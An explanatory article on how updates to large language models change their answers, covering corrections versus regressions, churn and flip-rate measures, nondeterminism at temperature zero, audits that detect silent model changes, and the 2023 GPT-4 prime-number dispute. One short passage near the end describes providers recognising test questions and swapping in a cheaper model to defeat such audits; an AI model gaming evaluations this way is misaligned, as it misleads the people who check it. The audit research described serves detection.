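# When an updated language model changes its answer: correction or regression

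## What can a changed answer mean?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions and write. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. Developers update these models every few weeks or months, and an updated model sometimes gives a different answer to the same question.

Suppose a surgeon has removed a woman's thyroid because of a small cancer. In spring she asks a chatbot whether she should now have radioactive iodine, which destroys leftover thyroid tissue, and it advises against it. In autumn she asks again in the same words, and it recommends the treatment. She has no medical training and no one to ask which answer is right. The newer answer may have corrected an error, or it may have replaced a good answer with a bad one. It is also possible that both are wrong, or that doctors would consider both acceptable.

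### What an update alters

A version, or snapshot, is one fixed state of a model. It consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to text. Developers first train a model on a broad range of text, then train it further to shape its style and behavior. More training of either kind changes the weights and so produces a new version.

An answer also depends on things other than the model's weights. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers put in front of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates these instructions in its apps, but the updates don't apply to its programming interface (API). Chats with web search use different instructions, which Anthropic does not publish there, and the pages a search returns change from day to day. Answers also depend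 on how long a model thinks. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026 because users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the "Extended" setting, meant for harder questions, by mistake, and fixed this on 4 February. The model kept the same name through both changes.

A model's name is generally a poor guide to whether the model has changed. Some names do refer to a single version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a model ID in the API always leads to the same weights, and a new version gets a new ID. But Anthropic may still change the systems around the weights, such as the safety filters or the rules for picking words, and it warns that this can cause small differences in behaviour. Other names are pointers that companies move from one version to another. Google moves its "latest"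 names to each new release after two weeks' notice. OpenAI introduced the name "chat-latest" on 28 May 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, moved it to another snapshot on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. On 25 September, OpenAI also fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at handling images. Both models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who work with images to rerun their tests.

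In the consumer apps, the name identifies the version even less precisely. "GPT-6" in ChatGPT means GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for everyone else, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026). 9to5Mac reported that in August 2026 OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday conversation in ChatGPT, although a model with that name was already on the market. Reopening an old chat does not bring back the old model either. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models.

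So the woman with the thyroid question cannot tell from the name whether her two answers came from two versions, or from one version with different instructions, tools or thinking time. The same version with the same setup may even have given both answers, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random.

### Right and wrong, before and after

If someone has the right answers, a before-and-after comparison has four possible results for each question: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, or wrong both times. The last should be split in two, because a model that is wrong twice may repeat its error or make a new one.

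*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares how successive versions of several freely downloadable models answer the same test questions. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test's answer key counts as right, and its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Both versions chose the most likely word at every step, so random sampling did not cause the change. In the table below, only the regression is real, and the other rows are invented examples based on the same question.

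| Old version | New version | Name | Does the answer change? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right both times | No | Blue whale, then blue whale |
| Right | Wrong | Regression | Yes | Blue whale, then howler monkey |
| Wrong | Right | Correction | Yes | Howler monkey, then blue whale |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | Shared error | No | Howler monkey, then howler monkey |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | Wrong-to-wrong change | Yes | Howler monkey, then lion |

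Without the answer key, the table has only two rows, "changed" and "unchanged". The user can't tell whether a changed answer is a correction, a regression or a switch from one wrong answer to another, or whether an unchanged answer is right or wrong.

Some regressions are easy to catch because arithmetic can check the answer, which it can't do for the medical question. Another of Sheng and Lu's questions asks how much a teacher earns in a week from five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying 15 dollars each. Qwen2.5 correctly answered 7,425 dollars. Qwen3 answered 2,925, which is the result of counting the five weekday classes once instead of five times.

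Research papers mostly use the term "flip" for a changed answer. The term comes from image classification, where *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used "negative flip" for what is here called a regression and "positive flip" for a correction. Its motivating example was photo software that improves on average after an update but mislabels pictures that the old version labeled correctly. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) applied these terms to language processing. It took "regression" from software testing, where the word means that something stops working after an update. This meaning is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name.

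Neither paper splits the "wrong both times" cell by whether the two wrong answers match. Yan and colleagues count an image as consistent whenever both models mislabel it, even if the wrong labels differ. This does not matter in the example Xie and colleagues use to illustrate their four cells, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. With only two possible answers, one wrong answer cannot change to another, so a changed answer proves that exactly one version was right, though not which. Most questions to a chatbot have many possible wrong answers, so both versions may be wrong even when the answer changes.

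### Counting the changes

Churn is the share of questions on which two versions give different answers. The word goes back at least to 2016, when Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, described successive models whose wins and losses partly cancel out. Anyone can measure churn without an answer key, by comparing the two sets of answers. Accuracy needs the key. In terms of the table:

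churn = corrections + regressions + wrong-to-wrong changes

gain in accuracy = corrections − regressions

A small gain in accuracy can therefore hide many changed answers. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that gains one percentage point because it corrects 6% of the answers and spoils 5%. The two models' accuracies set limits on the churn, which *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) calculates for an old model that is right 90% of the time and a new one that is right 91%. Churn can be as low as 1% if the new model keeps every right answer and adds a few. The upper limit is 19%, because two models can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, and their errors, 10% and 9% of the questions, cover 19% if they do not overlap.

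Wrong-to-wrong changes are easy to overlook in such calculations. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of identical design, trained on the same images from different random starting points. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, and they differed on 10.4%. The researchers assumed equal numbers of corrections and regressions, so they halved the 10.4% to get a regression rate of 5.2%. If the 10.4% includes images that both classifiers mislabelled in different ways, the regression rate is lower.

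The usual measure of regressions is the negative flip rate, which is defined in two ways. Yan et al., Xie et al. and Cai et al. divide the number of regressions by the total number of questions. Sheng and Lu divide it by the number of questions the old version answered correctly. If the old version answered 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new version gets 40 of those 800 wrong, the negative flip rate is 4% by the first definition and 5% by the second. The first rate equals the second multiplied by the old version's accuracy.

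The regression rate over all questions is close to the rate over the old version's right answers when that version was strong, but well below it when the version was weak. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Sheng and Lu found 10 to 17 regressions per update, and the old versions had between 43 and 125 usable right answers. Ten regressions are 6% of 164 problems but 23% of 43 right answers. The rate over all questions describes the whole test, while the rate over right answers is closer to what users want to know if they relied on the old version with good reason.

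All these counts need a rule for when two answers are the same. Sheng and Lu compare the chosen option in multiple-choice tests and the final number in mathematics. They run programs against a set of tests, so two different programs can both be right. For ordinary prose, somebody has to judge whether the substance has changed or only the wording.

### Thyroid questions, eleven months apart

*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on questions much like the woman's about radioactive iodine. The researchers gave 12 clinical scenarios to ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024 and again in March 2025, using the same prompt. Each scenario offered three or four options, and the researchers counted as correct the options that best matched the American and European guidelines of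 the time.

The paper reports that Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Gemini's total of right answers rose only from five to six. Two of its seven changes went from one wrong answer to another, so the other five must have been three corrections and two regressions.

One of the regressions concerned a 60-year-old woman with a 7 mm tumour. In 2024 Gemini recommended active surveillance, as the guidelines do, but in 2025 it recommended surgery to remove half the thyroid. One of the corrections concerned radioactive iodine after surgery for a tumour of the same size. When asked how likely it was to recommend the treatment, Gemini changed its answer from "less likely" to "unlikely", which is the guideline answer. For an 18 mm tumour it changed its answer from "likely" to "less likely", but the guideline answer is again "unlikely". This counts as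 a wrong-to-wrong change, although the new answer is closer to the guideline answer.

The figures for the other two chatbots, ChatGPT and Copilot, are inconsistent. For each, the paper reports three changes towards the guidelines and two away from them, which matches Copilot's total of five changes but not ChatGPT's total of four. It also reports that both rose from eight right answers to ten, but those changes would add only one right answer.

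It is also uncertain how many of the changes came from updates. The paper's main text lists two Gemini versions (1.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro) but only one model each for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Copilot (GPT-4 Turbo). Each date had only one round of questions, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

### Answers that fit no cell

In five of the 12 scenarios, the guidelines supported two options equally. One described a patient with a 2.5 cm lump and an inconclusive tissue sample, for whom doctors may repeat the needle biopsy or order a molecular test. ChatGPT chose the molecular test in 2024 and the repeat biopsy in 2025. Both answers were right, so the change counts towards churn but is neither a correction nor a regression.

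Long answers pose a different problem, because a new answer can correct one detail and get another wrong. Cai and colleagues encountered this in programs that analyze sentence structure, where an analysis can be wrong as a whole but right in parts. They counted regressions both for whole sentences and for the parts.

A new version may also decline to answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) studies a model given the option to abstain, and uses the negative flip rate to measure how many right answers are lost as a result. Counting these as losses seems fair to users who used to get a right answer. Replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" is harder to classify. It doesn't correct the error, but it may spare the user a bad decision. Refusals don't always reflect a model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos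 5*, the two models have the same capabilities, but only Fable 5 has safety classifiers, and programmers who use it have to plan for refusals and can have another Claude model retry the question.

Sometimes the right answer changes. The American Thyroid Association issued new guidelines in 2025, too late for Effraimidis and colleagues to use. Where the new guidelines differ from the old ones, an answer that was right in March 2025 may now be wrong, even if the model has not changed.

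Whether a changed answer counts as a correction or a regression also depends on whose judgement serves as the answer key. In the last of the 12 scenarios, a patient is free of disease a year after surgery, and the question is how far doctors should hold down TSH, a hormone that stimulates thyroid tissue. The guidelines favour a range of 0.5 to 2.0 units. In 2024 ChatGPT and Copilot chose that range, and Gemini chose 0.1 to 0.5. In 2025 all three chose 0.1 to 0.5. By the guidelines, ChatGPT and Copilot regressed and Gemini repeated its error. But the researchers had also put the scenario to 201 Greek endocrinologists, and 53% of them chose 0.1 to 0.5, while 20% chose the guideline range. If the specialists' majority is the answer key, ChatGPT and Copilot corrected their answers and Gemini was right in both years.

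## Would the old version have given the same answer again?

The woman with the thyroid question may have received both answers from the same version. A version often gives a different answer when asked the same question again, so a changed answer is evidence of an update only if the old version would have repeated its answer.

### Chance in the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score *z* for every token it knows, turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much the draw favours the top scores:

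probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / sum of exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*) over all tokens *j*

If the only possible tokens are "no", with a score of 2, and "yes", with a score of 1, the model picks "no" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 81% at 0.7, and more than 99% at 0.2. At temperature zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, which is called greedy decoding. Each token also influences the ones after it, so an early "yes" or "no" can determine the rest of the answer.

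Much of the resulting variation affects only the wording. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), nearly every repeat of a question to GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0.7 gave a new text. *Ask Again* (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity repeatedly and found that at most 6 in 10,000 pairs of answers matched word for word. The lists of items in the answers were more stable. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, pairs of answers averaged about 0.95 for ChatGPT and 0.69 for Gemini.

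The substance of an answer sometimes varies too. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had models grade the same 23 students' homework five times. GPT-4.1 gave 65% of the students the same total every time, while GPT-5 did so for only 13%, and its totals for a single student differed by up to five points. Temperature may explain the gap, since GPT-4.1 allows zero and the GPT-5 models in the study required at least 1, but the models also differ in other ways. Total test scores vary much less. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), scores on five runs of the same test never differed by more than 1.6 percentage points. But a total can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change, as it can between two versions.

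### Temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the same question can still get two answers, because computers round and this can make a total depend on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. Just above 1, the numbers this format can represent are about 0.008 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half that gap, so adding 1 rounds the total up to about 1.008. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the gap.

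The order of such additions depends on how many requests the provider's computers process in one batch, which changes with traffic. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, considers this the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed, the number that makes random draws repeatable, doesn't help because the seed doesn't affect rounding.

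Rounding matters only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, and all 62 were near-ties. If every step carried this risk independently, a 400-token answer would have a 53% chance of diverging somewhere. When the researchers had small models solve school mathematics problems, 54% of the answers diverged.

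Larger batches do not always cause more divergence. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-8B in which a batch of eight identical requests changed the output from the 58th token on, while batches of 32 and 128 gave the same text as a single request.

Such differences can turn a right answer into a wrong one, especially in models that reason at length before answering. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 1 point on a larger set of mathematics problems. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of this variation, but it takes more memory and computing time.

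### Inputs the user does not see

Many models also receive the current date in their system prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date for six open models on four tests, none of whose questions depended on it. With the date fixed, repeated runs matched exactly. Between two dates in 2024–2026, a median of 6.6% of the questions switched between right and wrong, and moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Accuracy changed by about 2 points, because most of the switches cancelled out. On the multiple-choice and mathematics tests, there were typically 1.4 times as many changed answers as switches, because some answers changed from one wrong answer to another.

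Small changes in wording or context can also change the answer. In the study of GPT-4o-mini, the share of distinct texts at temperature zero rose from 24% to 57% when the researchers slightly reworded the question. John D. Cook's blog describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT essentially the same question about OpenAI's programming interface. One got an answer that something was impossible, and the other got instructions for doing it. Cook lists their wording, personal settings and earlier conversations as possible reasons. If ChatGPT searched the web, it may also have retrieved different pages.

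Faults in the provider's systems can look like any of this. In August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently worsened Claude's answers. They looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026 with the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default for thinking effort, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep answers short. The company's tests before release had found no harm from the instruction, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one test. Customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected, so two people could have got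 different answers from the same version on the same day.

How much an answer varies without an update also depends on the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical questions about moral dilemmas. Claude models gave the same answer in about 98% of cases after two to four weeks, but a GPT model did so in only 86% after a few days. Users of that GPT model can expect about one answer in seven to change even if OpenAI changes nothing.

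### Ten answers from each version

Suppose a version advises against radioactive iodine 80% of the time and recommends it 20% of the time. Two answers from it will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the woman's "no" in spring and "yes" in autumn are weak evidence of an update. Comparing one answer from each version will also often miss a real change. If an update cuts the share of "no" from 80% to 30%, the two answers will still match 38% of the time.

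Asking the question repeatedly helps separate a change between versions from chance variation. Say the old version answers "no" in 8 of 10 fresh conversations and the new version in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the two versions behaved alike. In that case, all 167,960 ways to place the 11 "no" answers among the 20 conversations are equally likely. The old version gets eight or more in 5,860 of them, and the new version does in another 5,860, so the probability is 7.0%. Researchers usually ask for less than 5%, so even a drop from eight to three only suggests that the versions differ.

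| Answers per version | "No" from old version | "No" from new version | Probability if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 3% |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 6 | 0.4% |

With one answer from each version, the test can never find a change. With three it can't reach 5% even if every answer flips.

The answers should come from new conversations with the same wording and settings, preferably spread over several days. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Ten answers from one afternoon in spring and ten from one afternoon in autumn may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the version. The best comparison alternates between the versions, which is only possible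 while the old one is available. After that, the comparison has to rely on saved answers, and the woman has one.

The test doesn't require an answer key. The 7% would be the same whichever answer the guidelines support, so the test shows only that the new version recommends iodine more often.

### Reliable change on 2,000 questions

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) used repeated answers to compare versions on a whole test. The study took 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, with 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, all with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7. This comparison does need the answer key, because it counts right answers.

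Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index (RCI) from clinical psychology, where it helps to judge whether a patient has changed by more than the error of the questionnaire. If *p* is the share of right answers to a question, then:

RCI = (*p* new − *p* old) / S

S = √(SEM old² + SEM new²)

SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*)

SD measures how widely *p* varies across the questions. The reliability *r* reflects how closely five of the ten answers agree with the other five, and it was above 0.96 for all four models. SEM is the resulting measurement error of one version, and S is the measurement error of the difference between two versions. Cacioli counts a change as reliable if the RCI is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

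| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| **All 2,000 questions** | | |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| Improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| **Without questions that were always right or always wrong in both versions** | 952 questions | 652 questions |
| No reliable change | 37.9% | 14.1% |
| Improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
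| Deteriorated | 28.4% | 39.0% |

The Llama figures are inconsistent. The shares of all 2,000 questions amount to 426 changed questions, but the shares of the 952 amount to 591. The Qwen figures consistently give 306 improvements and 254 deteriorations, so Qwen3's gain of 2.8 points is the net result of 560 changes.

In both pairs, a shift of only two right answers in ten was enough to count as a reliable change. A question that both versions answer correctly half the time would shift by at least that much in about half of all comparisons by chance. The threshold is this low because the formula applies one average error to every question, and most questions hardly varied. The Qwen result still holds, since the median shift among its changed questions was nine answers in ten. By Fisher's test, a shift of that size has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 if nothing has changed.

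Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes would appear by chance. In 95% of the shuffles, Qwen had at most 299 improvements and at most 299 deteriorations. The 306 real improvements exceeded this limit, but the 254 real deteriorations did not, so Cacioli concludes that chance could have produced that many deteriorations.

This does not show that the deteriorations are noise. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 560 changes also gives a limit of 299, so the shuffling apparently swapped all ten answers to a question at once. Such a test can show whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not whether random sampling could have produced either. The size of the changes is more informative. Cacioli's figures for the average shift and the gain in accuracy imply that Qwen gave about seven fewer right answers out of ten on a question where it deteriorated.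 For Llama, the limit of 229 fits the total of 426 changes. Cacioli compares it with counts of 321 and 270, which belong to the total of 591, so the comparison is not evidence either way.

Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen3 got worse at law, but each improved in the other three subjects. Someone who chose Qwen3 for legal questions because of its higher overall score would have chosen the version that was worse at law.

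For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared a single greedy answer from each version. This comparison flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) had no reliable change. In the abstract, Cacioli describes this as 25% of unchanged questions, but 83 is only about 5% of those. The comparison also missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%), though some of those 179 may be noise, given the low threshold.

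### Why the best answers seem to get worse

In both pairs, questions that the old version nearly always got right mostly deteriorated, and questions it nearly always got wrong improved. Of the 187 Llama questions that the old version got right at least eight times out of ten, 105 deteriorated and none improved. This is partly because a question already at ten out of ten can't improve. Cacioli also removed the questions that stayed at ten, so any perfect score left in the analysis must have dropped.

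Another part is regression to the mean, a statistical effect unrelated to software regressions. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It gets about 800 right on the first try. If it answers those 800 again, it will get about 160 wrong, because some of the first answers were lucky. The negative flip rate, measured over the old right answers, is 20% even though the model hasn't been updated. If it also retries the 200 questions it first got wrong, it will get about 160 right, which looks like a correction rate of 80%.

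When someone collects an old version's good answers and checks whether the new version repeats them, some of the apparent regressions would have occurred even without the update. Asking the old version the same questions again shows how many.

Cacioli argues that regression to the mean cannot explain the losses in physics and law, because it would affect every subject alike. This holds only if the old version did about equally well in each subject. A subject in which the old version had more high scores could lose more through regression to the mean.

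### Finding out whether the model has changed

Auditors can also test for a change of model before anyone notices a different answer. They compare many outputs from before and after, as in the iodine example, but choose questions that are likely to reveal a change instead of the most important ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the outputs of Llama models at commercial providers with outputs from Meta's published weights. In summer 2024, the outputs of 11 of 31 services differed from those of the published weights.

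Some providers disclose the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain far more information than the chosen token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded these probabilities for the first token of the reply. The probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in their averages. Over four months they found 37 suspected changes, none in OpenAI's 19 services. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but would not give details.

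When the probabilities are hidden, near-ties between tokens can serve the same purpose. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) searched for very short inputs to which a model gives varying replies at temperature zero. The top tokens are almost tied on these inputs, so even a tiny change in the weights can cause one of them to be chosen every time. The study monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider's public log confirmed that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

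Providers' own labels are less useful for this. OpenAI used to attach a "system fingerprint" to its responses to identify the setup that produced them. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request to six model names for two months. Even the dated snapshots, which are supposed to stay fixed, returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints each. A label that changes this often can't be used as a warning, and it doesn't show whether the answers changed.

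Small shifts can matter when a model makes many decisions. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide how much to invest in start-ups that differed only in their founders' names and universities. One model was still available under the same identifier a year later. It still favoured graduates of elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk by about a fifth. The change was larger than chance would explain, but Facchini could not determine what the provider had done.

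A provider that wanted to hide a change could also defeat such checks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise test questions and treat them differently, or that mix answers from the advertised model with answers from a cheaper one.

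## Can an answer change without the model knowing more or less?

Suppose the woman with the thyroid question asks each version ten times. The old one nearly always advises against radioactive iodine, and the new one nearly always recommends it. Chance can't explain the difference. But the new version may have no more or less information about thyroid cancer than the old one. It may just recommend treatment more often in borderline cases, as one doctor may do more often than another who has read the same guidelines.

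A model's capability is what it can do, and its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Training can change the behaviour without changing the capability much. The best-known dispute over this distinction involved prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. All other whole numbers above 1 are composite.

### The prime-number dispute of 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one test, they asked the models whether numbers were prime and told them to think step by step. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the first preprint reported that GPT-4 classified 97.6% of 500 numbers correctly in March and only 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's accuracy rose.

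In *ChatGPT's performance is declining in some areas*, Matsakis (2023) linked the result to users' complaints that the chatbot had got worse. Fortune (2023) wrongly described the test as asking the model about a single number, 17077, repeatedly.

All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got a perfect score. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) therefore tested the same versions on 500 composites, each the product of two primes above 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that the updates had only changed their guesses.

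They also found that the March version usually appeared to do the calculation without doing it. For 19997, the output was a list of the primes up to 139 as possible divisors, followed by the conclusion that none of them worked, with no division shown. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that GPT-4's later training might have contained fewer primes and more composites, which would have changed its default answer. OpenAI declined to comment on the preprint.

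### How far the revised paper answers the objection

In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues tested the models on 500 primes and 500 composites between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The breakdown of GPT-4's answers confirms what Narayanan and Kapoor found about the June version. It answered "composite" for 499 of the 500 composites and 488 of the 500 primes, or 98.7% of all the numbers (the paper misprints this as 99.7%). It got the other 12 primes right, the same 2.4% as in the first preprint.

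The March version did more than answer "prime" every time. If it again got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have got about 70% of the composites right to score 84.0% overall. But most of these composites were easy, because Chen and colleagues drew them at random. About 19 in 20 composites in this range have a factor below 30, and about two thirds end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those two thirds composite and every other number prime would also score about 84%. The paper's examples fit this pattern, since the March version correctly classified 16450 and 9175 as composite but wrongly stated that 4323 is not divisible by 3. A few examples can't prove that it relied on the last digit, but a score of 84% is no evidence that it could do more.

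In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues also offer an explanation for the fall. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March but only four in June, because the model no longer wrote out any steps. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed this too, but thought it made little difference because the March version mostly wrote out steps without carrying them out. Chen and colleagues tested whether the steps mattered by also asking for the answer alone. They did the same with a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

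| GPT-4's accuracy | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, told to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes, bare answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers, told to think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, bare answer | 27.0% | 32.0% |

Writing out steps raised the March version's accuracy on primes by 24 points, though the model may have used them only to check the last digit. Without the steps, the March version's lead over the June version on primes shrinks from 33 points to 9, and on happy numbers the June version is 5 points better.

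Most of the fall came from the June version's failure to reason step by step when asked. This was a real regression for anyone who relied on that prompt, since they got worse answers. But the study does not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability, because nobody found a prompt that made the June version reason and then compared the results.

GPT-3.5 improved partly because the June version reasoned before answering. The March version tended to write "No" first and then reason that the number was prime, and the researchers counted the "No" as its answer.

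### Always yes and always no

Suppose that, when asked whether a number is prime or composite, an old version of a model always answers "prime" and a new version always answers "composite". Neither can tell the two kinds of number apart, so which version scores higher depends entirely on the choice of questions.

| Test questions | Old version | New version | The update looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
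| 500 primes | 100% | 0% | A collapse |
| 500 composites | 0% | 100% | A triumph |
| 500 of each | 50% | 50% | No change |
| Random numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | 11% | 89% | A large improvement |

The churn is 100% in all four tests. A balanced test avoids a misleading drop or gain in accuracy, but its accuracy figures don't show that every answer has changed.

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates two things that accuracy mixes. Sensitivity is how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they say yes. If *H* is the share of primes that a model calls prime and *F* is the share of composites that it calls prime, then:

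sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For GPT-4, *H* fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and *F* fell from about 30% to about 0.2%. Its criterion therefore rose from −0.7 to 2.4, meaning it became extremely reluctant to answer "prime". Its sensitivity fell from 2.5 to 0.9, but the June figure is uncertain because that version called only 13 numbers prime.

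The criterion can also differ between recent releases of the same size. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether a tool suits a situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Each question has a score from −3 to 3 for how much the tool would help, and "yes" is correct above zero. They estimated the score at which each model says yes half the time. It was 2.18 for one release of Mistral-Small-24B and −1.10 for a later one. The earlier release was too reluctant to say yes, and the later one often approved tools that would make things slightly worse. Switching to the later release would have changed many answers from "no" to "yes", some rightly and some wrongly.

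Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion deliberately, by adjusting several models' internal activity and then training the models to imitate their own adjusted answers. The models became more likely to say yes, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Accuracy rose in models that had said yes too rarely and fell in models that had said it too often, so the same shift can produce mostly corrections in one model and mostly regressions in another.

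There is also evidence from inside models that answers can change while the underlying information remains. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models, which had been through only their first broad training, with versions trained further. Simple classifiers (probes) could detect from the models' internal states whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The models' answers made little use of this information, and further training made the answers worse on average.

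Further training had the opposite effect when models judged whether statements containing a negation were true. The probes could detect whether a statement was true almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until further training fixed this. In both tasks, training mainly changed how the models used information they already had, although in some models it also changed the information itself. Later training can also make models lose knowledge, which is a different problem.

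### A stricter grader

An update can change how strictly a model grades. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The five updates changed the average mark by 19 to 133 points, more than chance would explain. In the table below, a negative figure means the model gave lower marks than human graders.

| Update | Average difference from human marks | Change | Correlation with human marks |
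|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
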